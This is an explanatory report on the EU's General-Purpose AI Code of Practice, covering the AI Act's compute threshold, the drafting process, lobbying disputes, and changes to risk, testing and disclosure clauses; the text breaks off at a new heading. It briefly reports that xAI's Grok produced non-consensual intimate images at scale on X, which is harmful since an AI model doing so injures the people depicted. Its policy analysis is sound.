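# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI and the Pressure to Delay and Simplify the AI Act

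## What is the code, and which law does it serve?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, published the code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories undertake to follow the code, and can then point to it when regulators ask how they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act contains the binding duties, and the code sets out one way to meet them. The Commission promotes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as the way with the least paperwork and the most legal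 certainty.

### How the Act came to cover models

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It would have imposed strict obligations on software that screens job applicants and almost none on a spam filter. Lee and Chaudhry's *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes the proposal as "conspicuously devoid" of references to general-purpose AI. The omission mattered because thousands of applications can be built on one model, and a regulator who examines each application separately may miss risks that come from the model itself.

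*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes the popular account that ChatGPT exposed this gap in November 2022. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned of the gap along with other groups in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk helped shape the provisions he defends, so he has a stake in the story, but the sequence of official steps supports him. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (the body in which member states' governments negotiate EU laws), suggested in November 2021 that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took over the chair and pressed the point through 2022. By the end of that year, the Council had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should bear some obligations. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with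 tiered rules for what it called foundation models, and the two institutions settled their differences in closed negotiations that ended in December 2023.

Neither institution had asked for a code of practice. The idea seems to go back to November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing untested legal rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. The final deal kept binding duties in the law and left the detail to a code. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

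### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider, meaning the company or body that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute stresses that the provider's home country makes no difference, and that a company can also come within the Act by building its model into a product of its own and selling that in the EU. As the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets them out, the provider's four duties are to:

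- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to regulators on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its architecture and weights (the numbers that training produces) public. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk, which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

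Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must also comply with Article 55. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the first two requirements. Providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that its development, release or use may create. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

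A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for the upper tier. Under Article 52, as given in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the two weeks start earlier if it becomes known that the model *will* meet the condition, so the duty can arise during training. It is less clear how far the rules apply to models that a company keeps for its own use. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act.

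### The compute threshold

Lawmakers needed a practical test for systemic risk because it can't be measured directly. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to be classified as posing this risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria the Commission considers for designation, which are set out in an annex to the Act and include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the computation used.

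In practice a shortcut does most of the sorting. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

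6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is well above the line. With the same data and 70 billion parameters the result is:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This model was trained with 63% of the computation needed to reach the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach it at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model could also cross it without growing if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The threshold is based on the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

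For that reason, a provider can contest the presumption under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines by showing that, given its capabilities, the model presents no systemic risk despite its training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

The dispute over the threshold comes from a mismatch inside the Act. Recital 111, part of the law's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy hosted by PPC Land (2025), similarly describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. That standard rises as the leading models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25. As computing gets cheaper, developers some way behind the leaders will train models that exceed the threshold without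 matching the most advanced models.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter made the same point on the day the code came out. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed throughout that only "about 5-15 providers" would face the systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They wrote that the threshold may have been right when the Act passed, but that estimates pointed to hundreds of models above it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, set up a fast, reliable procedure for contesting the presumption, explore thresholds based on capabilities, and state in its enforcement priorities that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

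*From Code to Compliance*, a 2025 brief by Prović and Lisa Soder, put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025 and called this a notable discrepancy with the intended scope. This figure is not directly comparable with the drafters' because they counted providers, and a large developer may have several models above the threshold. Thirty-three models could come from fifteen companies or fewer. The projected growth is better evidence for the drafters' complaint than the 2025 count.

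Governments also wanted a change, partly for other reasons. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own firms the burden, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, although work on the criteria for systemic risk had dropped down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold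 in the coming months and reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating it.

The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments. The Commission could change it without reopening the Act, because under Article 51 it must amend the thresholds by delegated act (a measure it adopts under powers given to it by the legislators) "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which leaves it a good deal of discretion. Meanwhile, the provider of a model that was large in 2023 but is ordinary in 2026 is in the upper tier unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, since better algorithms can produce them with less computation, and the Commission then has to rely on its power to designate.

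### The transparency and copyright chapters

Two of the code's chapters serve the lower tier, and they are short. Under the transparency chapter a signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form for each model, covering such matters as its architecture, licence, training data, energy use and intended uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the signatory keeps this record for at least ten years, supplies it to the AI Office on request, and normally answers requests from firms building on the model within 14 days. The copyright chapter has five measures. A signatory:

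- adopts a copyright policy and keeps it up to date;
- collects from the web only what it may lawfully access, without getting round paywalls and without visiting sites that authorities list as persistent infringers;
- obeys machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated crawlers what to leave alone;
- takes technical steps against infringing output;
- gives rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

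Following all five measures does not settle whether the company has complied with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide. The code also does not cover the public summary of training content. The AI Office issued a separate template for that summary, and every provider has to use it, whether or not it has signed the code.

### What legal weight the code carries

EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards for this kind of detail. European standardisation bodies write them at the Commission's request, but the process can take years, which was too long for duties that were to apply in August 2025. The Act therefore lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears, with no end date for this arrangement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked for a standard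 on general-purpose models.

The code is also a weaker instrument than the harmonised standards it stands in for. A company that meets a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A signatory of the code gets no such presumption. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* counts twelve commitments across the code's three chapters. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. That confirmation concerns the text of the code. The Commission still judges case by case whether a signatory complies with the Act, and it could in principle find against a company that had followed the code.

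Uuk grants that critics reasonably ask whether regulation can rely so heavily on a voluntary code. Part of the answer is that companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act as those that do. They must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. As Prović observes, the code also indicates how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act, so a company that refuses to sign still has reason to read it closely.

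The law behind the code has since changed. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is best known for postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems (AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring), but it also rewrote part of the article on codes of practice. In the original version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together, and the Commission could then approve it and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not define what that status would add, but it might have made the code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that had not signed. The amended *Article 56* no longer provides for general validity. The Commission now assesses a code itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can still issue common rules of its own where a code is missing or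 inadequate.

### Three dates

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models released from that day on had to comply immediately, while those on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers, including fines, took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to providers to 24 August 2026.

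That last date applies to leading models as well as old and minor ones. The safety chapter gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the systems it is meant for. All three were on the EU market by July 2025, so their providers have until the summer of 2027 to make them comply, long after newer models have replaced them at the frontier.

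## How was the code written?

The drafters had little time. Article 56 of the Act, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, required a code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited applications to take part in the drafting and settled most of the procedure in that invitation.

### Who held the pen

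Anyone who met the conditions in the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) could join the plenary, the body of participants that met online to discuss the drafts. Companies needed existing or planned business in the EU. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations needed a presence there and had to represent a wider group. Academics could apply from anywhere but took part as individuals. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had applied by early September, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). The first plenary took place on 30 September 2024.

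These participants commented on the text but did not vote on it. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office chose them from volunteers for their expertise, independence and ability to run a large consultation. To count as independent, they could not have any financial interest that could affect their impartiality. The first working group covered transparency and copyright, the second the identification and assessment of systemic risks, the third technical safeguards, including cybersecurity, and the fourth companies' internal risk management, including incident reporting.

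Four of the thirteen led the first group: Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher who directs the ELLIS Alicante Foundation; Alexander Peukert, a copyright scholar at Goethe University Frankfurt; Rishi Bommasani, who studies the societal impact of general-purpose AI at Stanford; and Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. The other nine wrote the safety chapter. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's notice of their appointment, which gives their backgrounds at the time:

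- **Matthias Samwald** (chair, group 2), associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna's Institute of Artificial Intelligence;
- **Marta Ziosi** (vice-chair, group 2), postdoctoral researcher on standards for frontier AI at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative;
- **Alexander Zacherl** (vice-chair, group 2), independent systems designer, formerly at DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute;
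- **Yoshua Bengio** (chair, group 3), professor at the Université de Montréal and winner of the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning;
- **Daniel Privitera** (vice-chair, group 3), founder of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, and lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI;
- **Nitarshan Rajkumar** (vice-chair, group 3), doctoral candidate at Cambridge and former adviser to the UK technology secretary;
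- **Marietje Schaake** (chair, group 4), fellow at Stanford and member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019;
- **Markus Anderljung** (vice-chair, group 4), researcher on AI regulation and the governance of computing power, formerly seconded to the UK Cabinet Office;
- **Anka Reuel** (vice-chair, group 4), doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, working on technical AI governance.

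Zacherl and Rajkumar had both helped build the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Several of the others already worked on the safety or governance of advanced models.

The chairs' main task was to synthesise what participants sent in. Under the call, the final text was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into practice convincingly, which gave the chairs wide discretion. They did not have to answer comments individually, so in practice participants learned what had happened to their suggestions by reading the next draft.

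The AI Office kept several decisions for itself. It selected the participants and the chairs, set the timetable, gave legal advice and proposed the list of risks from which the second working group started. It also wrote two documents that the code depends on: the template for the public summary of training data and the guidelines on scope. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the guidelines would cover questions such as who counts as a provider and how far the rules apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Because the chairs wrote the duties without deciding which companies they applied to, they could only appeal to the Commission when they thought the compute threshold would catch too many.

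### From 22 measures to 12 commitments

The chairs began with 427 responses to a public consultation and a first workshop with model providers in October. They published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November. It contained 22 measures and many open questions to participants. The chairs intended to divide each measure into sub-measures and add key performance indicators (KPIs) to show whether a company had done what it promised. Participants had two weeks to comment in writing. The working groups met in the week of 18 November, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that participants could speak, question the chairs and answer their polls. The chairs received 354 written responses.

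The chairs published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December, five weeks after the first. Laura Caroli, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the two drafts in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. The second was twice as long. Its language was gentler, because most measures now began with "signatories commit to" instead of "signatories will", but its requirements were more demanding. For example, companies would have to review their Framework (the document describing how they manage systemic risk) every six months instead of every year. The chairs warned readers not to assume unchanged passages were settled, because they might not have worked on them yet.

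The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was planned for the week of 17 February and came out on 11 March. It had 2 commitments for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk, with the detailed measures in separate documents. It no longer included key performance indicators (KPIs). The chairs told participants not to expect them back and said that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This left the AI Office to read a company's own account of its conduct without a fixed list of indicators to check it against.

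| Version | Date | For all providers | For models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 5 measures | 17 measures, one of them the list of risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 2 commitments | 19 commitments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 2 commitments | 16 commitments |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 2 commitments | 10 commitments |

Most of the shrinkage came from merging. Between the second and third drafts, the chairs made the list of risks part of risk identification and the collection of evidence part of risk analysis. They also combined two commitments, on evaluating risks and on deciding whether to release a model, into one about whether the risks are acceptable.

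The final text consolidated the commitments further. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the first commitment, on the Framework, includes three that were separate in the March draft: assessing risk throughout a model's life, checking that the Framework is adequate, and notifying the AI Office. The chairs moved the provisions on outside assessors into the rules on risk analysis, and the promise not to retaliate against staff who report risks into a measure on "healthy risk culture". They also combined record-keeping and public transparency in a single final commitment.

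So the drop from 16 to 10 safety commitments is a poor measure of how much a signatory has to do. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in the final code. Five concern copyright and three transparency, which leaves 32 under the ten safety commitments. The third draft, from March, had a sixth copyright measure that was gone by July. It would have had companies make reasonable efforts to find out about protected works in datasets they obtained from others.

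By the end of April, the chairs were clearly going to miss the 2 May deadline. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the AI Office had emailed participants to expect the text "ahead of August 2025". The Commission had also just received a letter from the US government objecting to the code. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

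In a closing message to participants, posted by the picture agency association CEPIC, the AI Office counted more than 1,600 responses over the three drafting rounds. The first two drafts drew 690 in total. Even if the 1,600 includes the 427 answers to the original consultation, the third draft drew about 480, more than either earlier draft. It was also the last draft on which participants could comment in this way. The chairs cut the number of commitments from 16 to 10 afterwards, and the Commission published no draft between March and July.

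### The dispute over access

Model providers had a channel to the drafters that nobody else had. The AI Office had said from the start that it would invite them to separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round because the code was addressed to them. The first took place on 23 October 2024 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission promised high-level minutes to all plenary participants.

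On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation into how the code was drafted, based on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could join only the working groups and plenaries. For these meetings, they submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on one another's; the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves, and a participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said they could react to speakers only with emojis. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before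 seeing the document under discussion.

Insiders also told the two groups that participants never received the promised minutes. Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to the Article 19 participant, the chairs told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge, telling Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had equal chances to contribute, using "the same channels". His claim about equal chances and channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which say providers had workshops in addition to the plenary. The timing of the civil society workshop also fits the Commission's statement on 11 March that the chairs were planning to invite such groups to additional sessions. The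 claim about the minutes is weaker evidence because it rests on unnamed sources.

A better defence of the workshops than Regnier's is that the Act allowed the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up the code, while other groups "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since civil society got a place that the law did not guarantee and providers got direct access. Some in industry thought they were the ones at a disadvantage. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Caroli put industry at roughly a fifth of the participants and warned that a code written against the companies would have no legitimacy, since they were free not to sign it. The complaints from both sides can be true, because providers were few in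 the plenary but met separately with the drafters, who needed their signatures.

The effect of this access is harder to establish. The investigators found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for a weaker duty on illegal discrimination, and the third draft made that change. This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but we can't tell from it whether the workshops mattered, because the companies had also sent their papers to member states.

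A second complaint concerned the consultants the AI Office hired to support the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had contracted in 2023 to help deploy Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies, Accenture had bought Intellera in 2024, and the think tank's paying members included the large technology companies. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported on 4 June that the two groups had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Insiders said the consultants' work was mostly organisational but included reviewing or summarising written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management the investigators consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could compromise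 the contractors.

The sharpest accusation came at the end, in an opinion article titled *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Paul Nemitz, who had just retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wrote on 30 June that a few leading US companies had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. News reports support part of this. On 10 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* that the Commission was working to win leading companies' support, although they had not seen the critical copyright provisions. Bertuzzi (2025) then reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been invited to a meeting on 2 July at which they would see the final version. The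 public saw it eight days after that meeting.

The drafters' 10 July statement on the safety chapter did not address the accusation. In it, they described the chapter as the product of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and "dealing with challenging legal constraints". Without the intermediate texts, outsiders cannot tell which changes made after March came from the written comments and which came from the meetings with companies.

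## What did scientists and civil society say was being weakened, and did the text change?

Critics aimed almost all their public objections at the third draft of 11 March 2025, the last version published before the final text. Because no company signed that draft, each objection is best judged by tracing the disputed clause from the earlier drafts to the final code. The clauses did not all change in the same direction.

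### Risks to fundamental rights and democracy

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. Signatories also committed to considering other risks, including surveillance, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, and harm to democratic processes.

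The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks, a change Google and Microsoft had requested in identical words. The draft instead listed it under "Other types of risks for potential consideration" in an appendix.

The most authoritative objection came from people who had negotiated the Act. On 25 March, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that assessing risks to rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". Carme Artigas had represented the member states in the final talks. The other seven signatories were current or former members of the European Parliament from four political groups. They said reinterpreting an agreed law through a code was undemocratic, and wanted Virkkunen to reject the text if necessary. Brando Benifei,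 one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune (2025) the next day that the political climate might have contributed to the change.

"Suddenly" fits discrimination better than the other risks. Privacy was already off the compulsory list in December, although signatories had to commit to considering it. Election interference was covered under manipulation, which is still compulsory in the final text.

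The legal dispute is about the Act's definition of systemic risk. Benifei and colleagues argued that the chairs had confused two questions: which models fall into the upper tier, and which risks their providers must assess. Advanced capabilities help decide the first, they wrote, but providers must assess all the systemic risks such a model may pose, including those to fundamental rights. They quoted the part of the definition that mentions those rights but left out its opening condition, that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models.

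Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, share the critics' worry but blame the Act itself, which they read as tying systemic risk to frontier models. They think this is too narrow, since discrimination or false information can cause widespread disruption whichever model produces it. The chairs therefore had the better case on the wording, but the negotiators had better evidence of what lawmakers intended, because the Act's preamble lists harmful bias, disinformation and harm to privacy among possible systemic risks.

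One reply accepts the chairs' reading. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, cited research showing that larger models understood African-American English better but could still be more prejudiced against it. A bias that grows with scale is arguably specific to advanced capabilities. Research on one dialect can't settle the matter for every kind of discrimination, but it makes a blanket exclusion hard to defend.

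The chairs had a practical answer too. The third draft called the optional risks "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's main duties on rights apply to high-risk AI systems, so they do not reach a product built on a powerful model if the product's own use is not high-risk.
- The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, demands rights assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
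- Data protection authorities decide case by case whether their law covers a model.
- The Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant technology companies, contains no rights assessment at all.

CDT's most convincing argument is that the AI Act makes providers report serious incidents that breach EU laws on fundamental rights, so under the third draft a company might have had to report a kind of harm it had never had to assess. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for the engine and don't separately certify every vehicle that contains it.

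Sixteen organisations and individuals also protested in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter sent to Virkkunen after the negotiators' letter. The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council. They objected in particular that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had become optional concerns. The chairs had explained that the draft built on safety frameworks many companies already used, but the signatories replied that only one of those frameworks set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse content. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

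A later case partly supports them. Grok, xAI's model, produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a nearly perfect example of the systemic risk that arises when a company joins a model to a platform. The case also gives the chairs some support, because the Digital Services Act covers X.

A short list has the advantage of concentrating effort on the gravest harms, because each compulsory risk obliges a company to define measurable levels of danger and run demanding tests. In the second draft, the chairs said their criteria included whether a risk could materialise quickly, set off other risks, prove irreversible or let a few people do great damage, and whether a developer could assess it in the model itself. An engineered pandemic fits these criteria well, but discrimination usually builds up over many separate decisions,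 and much of it depends on how an employer or a bank uses the model.

However, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected to the compulsory list in its comments, *EU AI Act*, as it had in the first round. It preferred to focus on "more immediate concerns" rather than predictions about technology years away.

The final text drops the optional appendix and requires signatories to search for five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples they "will draw upon" include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and both kinds of abusive image. But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, which now has four entries, and the disputed condition remains. In the version the Future of Life Institute reproduces, an "essential characteristic" of a systemic risk is that it is "specific to high-impact capabilities". A company can therefore put discrimination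 on its initial list, conclude that it does not meet this condition, and drop it. The company must still describe its search to the AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning.

Two of the critics were largely satisfied. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, found that the text no longer treats rights as secondary. Benifei and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the code as a balance between industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. ALLAI's verdict is a little generous, because companies must now look for risks to rights but can still set those risks aside fairly easily.

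### Evaluation by outside experts

The external testing duty was loosened early and then tightened again. *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, a news report by The Decoder on the first draft, quoted a broad commitment that "Signatories will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The report also noted that the Act did not provide for such audits. The Act's preamble mentions internal or external testing, which providers took to mean that they could choose between them.

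Companies also told the chairs that there were few qualified evaluators and that a compulsory outside test might turn into a licence they needed before every release. The second draft gave them much of what they wanted. It required outside assessors only if a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. Laura Caroli of CSIS thought this was probably the draft's most notable concession to industry. She wrote that groups concerned with long-term risks still wanted outside assessment to be mandatory, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

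In March the chairs moved back towards the original idea. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required signatories to obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments" before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". CDT welcomed this but complained that assessors would examine only the risks the company had identified. The draft did not require them to point out risks the company had missed.

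Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, proposed a firmer rule that would require outside assessment by default and exempt only companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They argued that testers of AI models have wide discretion over their methods, so a company that tests its own model both designs the test and judges the result. They added that EU law already requires third-party checks on syringes and boilers. The comparison is imperfect because model evaluators, unlike boiler inspectors, often have no settled tests to apply. But the lack of settled methods also strengthens their first argument, since it gives a company more room to choose methods that make its model look good.

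On 25 June, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. They warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". One of their three main demands was mandatory third-party testing, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*.

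The final code makes outside evaluation the default, with two exceptions. One applies when a company has searched and found nobody suitable. The code's example of a proper search is "a public call open for 20 business days", or four working weeks. Soder and Oueslati had proposed the same period, though the chairs may not have taken the idea from them. A company that uses this exception must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

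The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already on the market. ALLAI objects that models with similar designs can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. The third draft, from March, also called for outside assessments of systemic risk that included model evaluations. The final text requires only the evaluations, so a company does not have to let outsiders review its wider judgement about risk. CDT's complaint about overlooked dangers went unanswered.

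### Indicators and deadlines

The loss of the key performance indicators in March drew less protest than the other changes. Neither the Act's negotiators, nor CDT, nor the civil society coalition mentioned it in their March statements.

Losing some of the second draft's indicators mattered little. One was the percentage of commitments for which a company's Framework described a procedure, with a target of 100%, which a company could reach with bad procedures. Three others, also missing from the final text, would have mattered more because they set deadlines that an outsider could have checked without inside knowledge. Outside experts were to get access to a released model within 30 days of asking. Companies were to publish a new Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of a release.

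Caroli had given a reason for caution, writing that the Act does not prescribe such timelines and that they should help companies work to a common schedule without becoming "requirements that can trigger fines". The chairs also expected to revise the indicators, which they called preliminary. Some numbers remained in the measures, and one changed in the critics' favour. The second draft's indicator would have let outside experts publish their findings after a 60-day notification period, while the final code normally forbids companies to hold findings back for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. Another change went against the critics, making the Framework's regular review annual again.

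Protection for employees who report risks also became weaker. The second draft would have had companies with more than 50 staff set up reporting channels, and the third contained a plain promise not to retaliate. The final code includes that promise only as one example of a healthy risk culture. In their July statement, the chairs identified a legal obstacle, "the limitations of current legal protections", and urged the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers.

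### What the public may read

The December draft committed signatories "at a minimum" to publishing their Framework and their Model Reports or similar documents. They could remove details whose publication would increase systemic risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would harm the company more than it would benefit society. Under the third draft, companies would publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". CDT concluded that secrecy had become the default. CAIDP, commenting on the draft as a whole, complained that providers would have to disclose little more than contact details.

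The final clause still requires signatories to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary". For a Model Report, the summary must at least describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but a company can leave out sensitive commercial information. It need not publish anything about a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

Providers had argued since the first draft that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went further than the Act. The complaint about the burden is weak because, as the chairs observed in December, developers typically publish a model card or system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, when they release a model of this kind. The legal argument is stronger, because the Act requires providers to publish only a summary of their training content. But the scientists warned in June that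 companies were cutting back on voluntary disclosure, and a clause that lets companies judge when publication is necessary does little to stop that.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

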